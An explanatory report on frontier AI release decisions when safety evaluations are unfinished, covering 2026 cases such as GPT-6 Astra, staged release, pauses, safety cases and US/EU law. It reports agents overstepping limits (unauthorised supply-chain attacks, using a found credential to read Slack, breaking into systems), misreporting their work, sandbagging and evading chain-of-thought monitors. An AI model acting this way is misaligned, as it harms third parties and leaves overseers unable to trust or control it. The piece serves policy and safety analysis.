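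At a rate of 8.2%, 30 runs would have a 92% chance of showing at least one unsanctioned action, so a problem this common can be found without millions of users. With the models and a suitable test ready, the institute could have learned much the same thing before release.

The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Internet access is realistic for the many customers who let agents use it, but not for someone who only asks a chatbot questions. Hosted products normally run with their classifiers on. The trials therefore show what the agents may do with fewer safeguards, and 8.2% is not an estimate of how often customers will see this behavior.

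Classifiers might have stopped some of the 19 actions, particularly any that looked like hacking. They are less likely to stop an agent that oversteps its instructions through harmless-looking steps, such as changing a file it was supposed to leave alone. If they prevented the problem in nine out of ten affected runs, the rate would fall to about 0.8%, which is still roughly 8,000 affected runs in a million similar tasks. The nine-in-ten figure is a guess, and repeating the trials with the classifiers on would show the actual reduction.

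### What only wide use can reveal

OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps to reveal subtle problems. The company had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Evaluators cannot write tests for a use they do not know about, even if they have more time.

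That is a good argument for studying how people use models, but a weaker one for releasing a new version early. People had been using GPT-4o for almost a year before the April update. OpenAI could have learned about the demand for personal advice from the existing version, then tested the new one on similar conversations. Developers need to release the new model only to find faults that appear once real users have it, such as Grok 4's answer about its surname.

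Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the parliamentarians who criticised Google, compared experimental releases to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is too harsh for many chatbot faults. If a model has an irritating tone or gives a silly answer about its name, the developer can correct it in days and most users lose very little. Learning from use is reasonable when the early harm is small and reversible. Croft's comparison fits better when the harm is serious, such as when a person stops eating on ChatGPT's advice.

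To fix a harm after release, developers also have to notice it. They learned about sycophancy from user complaints, but someone who gets useful help with a biological weapon has no reason to report it. If Grok 4's filters had been missing or weak in July, xAI would probably not have learned this from ordinary feedback, and adding filters in August could not have undone any help the model had already given.

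## What can be done when evaluations are unfinished?

A developer that reaches its planned release date without all of its results has several ways to proceed, which differ in what they do about the missing knowledge:

| Option | Effect on the missing knowledge | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | The gap remains, but the release depends less on it | The safeguards do not work, or the danger is one that nobody considered |
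| Release in stages | Early users supply evidence while exposure is small | The harm is rare, or a single case is too many |
| Wait | Testers can fill the gap | Nobody runs the missing tests, or rivals release equally dangerous models |
| Show the evidence to more people | Results reach people who can challenge them | The developer chooses what they see |

### Assuming the worst

Developers' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. Because it is hard to show that a model falls short of a threshold, developers have sometimes applied the stronger safeguards without knowing whether the model needed them:

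| Model | Release | Feared ability | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Helping people with basic training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Anthropic could not clearly rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Helping a novice to cause severe biological harm | OpenAI had no definitive evidence of it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Enabling serious cyberattacks | OpenAI could not rule it out |

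For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers to block detailed help with such weapons and strengthened the protection of the model's weights against theft. Anthropic could then release the model without first determining whether it had crossed the threshold.

This approach relies more on tests of the model's safeguards and less on tests of its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives results for one safeguard of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September. The model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI designed its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

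A refusal rate of 91.5% also gives little protection against someone persistent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 30 times would have a 93% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Adding a classifier that caught 99% of those answers would reduce the chance to about 2.5%. The real reduction could be much smaller, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. A developer therefore has to attack the two safeguards together to learn how well they work.

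Strong safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, and acknowledged that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

Assuming the worst doesn't protect against a danger nobody has thought of. For example, a filter for biological weapons would not have stopped the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from encouraging a person not to eat. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and most got close to zero for their commitments to look for unknown risks.

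### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI combined precautionary safeguards with a staged release for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety policy. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests.

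A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI applied stricter security during Astra's training and evaluation, before it had a firm answer. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

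| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release |
| 9 September | OpenAI revises its account of the behaviour tests |
| 28 September | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its tests of Astra's behaviour |
| 1 December | The institute publishes a harder test of Astra's hacking ability |

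OpenAI gathered stronger evidence in August. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. These flaws had been disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system.

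By 1 September, OpenAI had good evidence of Astra's hacking ability. It was less certain that its safeguards would stop criminals from using that ability, or that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by user and by function. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), it first gave access to selected organisations and planned to admit ordinary subscribers over the following days. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

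In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, OpenAI admitted a weakness in its monitoring, which was meant to catch whatever the tests had missed. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, but Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, it succeeded, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes got past the monitors. This made the monitoring less reliable, although OpenAI had little evidence of Astra evading the monitors without such instructions.

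A stage that lasts only a few days can reveal common faults but may miss rarer ones. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, reports that OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal tasks produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks. In one case, Astra found a credential and used it to read Slack messages. If such misbehaviour occurred once per 1,600 tasks, an organisation that gave Astra 500 similar tasks would have a 73% chance of seeing none.

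### Two tests that disagreed

OpenAI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. They ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the task | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

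OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another AI model simulated everything Astra encountered, so no real system was at risk.

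In those simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra still carried out some complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope.

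The results are compatible because the tests tempt models to misbehave in different ways. OpenAI had seen its agents attack Hugging Face and had a strong reason to train that behaviour out of the next model. A test modelled on the incident can show whether the training worked, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. AISI similarly said that its own methods draw on past incidents and may miss failures that no earlier model has shown.

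Neither figure is the rate customers would see. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI also ran its test without the usual cyber safeguards. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of failures does not show the model is reliable in other settings. Someone who read the original card on release day had less reason to doubt the 0%.

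AISI ran its tests before the release but published the results 25 days after it. Socket reports that the system card described the findings at launch, so OpenAI probably knew about them when it decided to release the model. If so, it did so because it trusted its safeguards to contain the behaviour.

The December test shows an advantage of assuming the worst. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even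 so, the result would have been alarming if OpenAI had released Astra under weaker protections in September. OpenAI had placed the model in its highest category three months before the test, so the result mostly confirmed that decision.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can also stage a release by giving defenders the model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla used its early access to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

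*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when such a head start is worthwhile. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Each round represents a week, and a step's chance of succeeding in that round depends on the AI model in use. A step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

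The table below gives the average time for a single flaw, calculated from their estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It leaves out another route in the model, in which attackers can learn about a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender sends out a patch | Attacker has a working attack | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both have Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
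| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, the attacker's lead grows, because the attacker has fewer steps and the new model speeds those up more than it does the defender's. The defender pulls ahead if it alone gets the model.

In the full model, the developer weighs this protection against the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues ran the calculation 150 times for each of four successive releases, varying the estimated abilities each time. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the runs. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws and about 12 weeks with one.

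The general idea is more reliable than the number of days. Landolt and colleagues estimated the probabilities rather than measuring them, by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts who worked from benchmark results. They had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and then chose one for which a limited head start made sense. The calculation covers at most three flaws and assumes that defenders can see exactly how far an attacker has got.

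The most doubtful assumption is that attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. On Epoch AI's index, the leading model has typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks, so a rival could release something as capable long before a 24-week head start ended. The head start could end even sooner if someone stole the model or a careless partner leaked it. Seven weeks is still useful if defenders work on the most important flaws first.

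### Pauses and a shelved release

Waiting can fill an information gap if someone uses the time to run the missing tests or make them safe to run. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work because their agents had behaved in ways that earlier evaluations had not revealed.

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller work under stricter rules, but waited longer to resume its larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by earning rewards. It restarted the main one on 28 August. Some small experimental runs were still on hold when Astra's release began.

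Anthropic wrote at the end of August that, after the three breaches during its own tests, it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. That week the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), training resumed only after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. OpenAI responded more cautiously than it had in July, when it restarted quickly.

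OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. The company had these results before the planned release and acted on them, as it had not done with testers' unease about GPT-4o in 2025.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. Infobae reports that when describing their work, the new models were more likely to leave out obstacles they had met, and that OpenAI was still investigating why. They also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals. One of the two complaints about GPT-6.1 concerned how it reported its work, so the delay did not fully solve that kind of problem. OpenAI may have judged the remaining fault less serious.

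Outsiders will find it hard to judge this decision because OpenAI did not announce in advance how honest a model's reports had to be. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, organisations in established industries usually decide what risk is acceptable before they measure it. A developer that pauses without such a standard can resume whenever it feels ready.

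### The case against pausing alone

In February 2026, months before these pauses, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology advances.

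The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. Suppose criminals would cause 100 units of harm with a new model, but 90 of those units would happen anyway through an equally capable model that a rival already sells. Delaying the release would then prevent only 10 units. But when a company's own agents break out of their test environment, stopping the tests prevents all of the harm they would have caused, whatever the rival does. The pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 were mostly responses to this kind of harm, so they were worthwhile even if no other company joined in.

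A developer also loses less by pausing if it and its rivals have all promised in advance to do so, since each can expect the others to stop too. Existing promises are too vague to create that expectation. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about actions like pausing, and that it was unclear who had the final decision. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. The scores are for written policies from before Anthropic's change, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

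Some companies also judge their risks relative to those their competitors have already created. If two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 5% more risk than the other's last model posed, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases, although no single decision looked reckless. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective decline and found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear explanation.

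### Letting other people see the evidence

Some information gaps exist because a result never reached the right person, and neither a pause nor a filter fixes that. One remedy is a safety case, like the one for the Sizewell B power station. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A missing test may go unnoticed in a list of completed tests, but it is easier to spot in a safety case because the claim that depended on it has no support.

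Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that safety cases for AI usually rely on: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm, or the model would not try to cause harm. OpenAI could no longer make the first argument about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. AISI's simulations weakened the third, so the case for release rested mainly on the safeguards, including monitors that Astra could sometimes evade. Writing the argument out this way would show a decision-maker which tests were worth waiting for. But the developer still writes it and could leave out a weak point.

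Outside evaluators embedded in a company could find what the developer overlooks. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. They could look at training runs, internal messages and incident reports instead of receiving a finished model for a week. Someone with that access in July might have connected the agents' messages from May with the outage that followed. They could also have missed it, as OpenAI's own security staff did, unless the company had told them where to look.

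METR has begun to examine companies' internal risks as well as individual models, with one exercise in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. Its access still depends on the companies. Of the 15 model evaluations on its public list, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download.

A developer can also report how it controls a model during internal use. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes alignment tests that a version had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI added a central system called Control Room, which can stop the models' tasks. These reports appeared on release day, too late to warn anyone about risks during the preceding months of internal use.

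### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to assess risks and publish information, but none simply requires them to finish every evaluation before release. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | Before release | At release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assess the most serious risks and decide whether they are acceptable | Give the EU's AI Office a report on the model | Keep monitoring, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
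| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use | Publish a report summarising the risk assessments and any role of outside evaluators | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Publish a report on the model | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

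The European code comes closest to requiring finished evaluations. Developers that sign it commit to completing a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to holding the model back if the risk is unacceptable. The code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, but this is not a fixed minimum. Developers acting in good faith can submit the final report up to 15 business days after release if they have already supplied an interim version.

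California's law is mainly about disclosure. It requires a developer to summarise the assessments it has carried out, but does not specify how many to run or how long they must take. A short set of tests could satisfy the law if the developer describes them accurately and follows its own framework. New York's law is similar and also sets no minimum test period.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear, particularly when a framework contains phrases such as "as appropriate". Because these fines are for breaking commitments in the framework, they also give developers a reason to commit to less.

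SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives officials some information about models the public may never see. But OpenAI's agents spent only three days breaking into Hugging Face, so a quarterly summary could at best have warned officials about weak controls beforehand.
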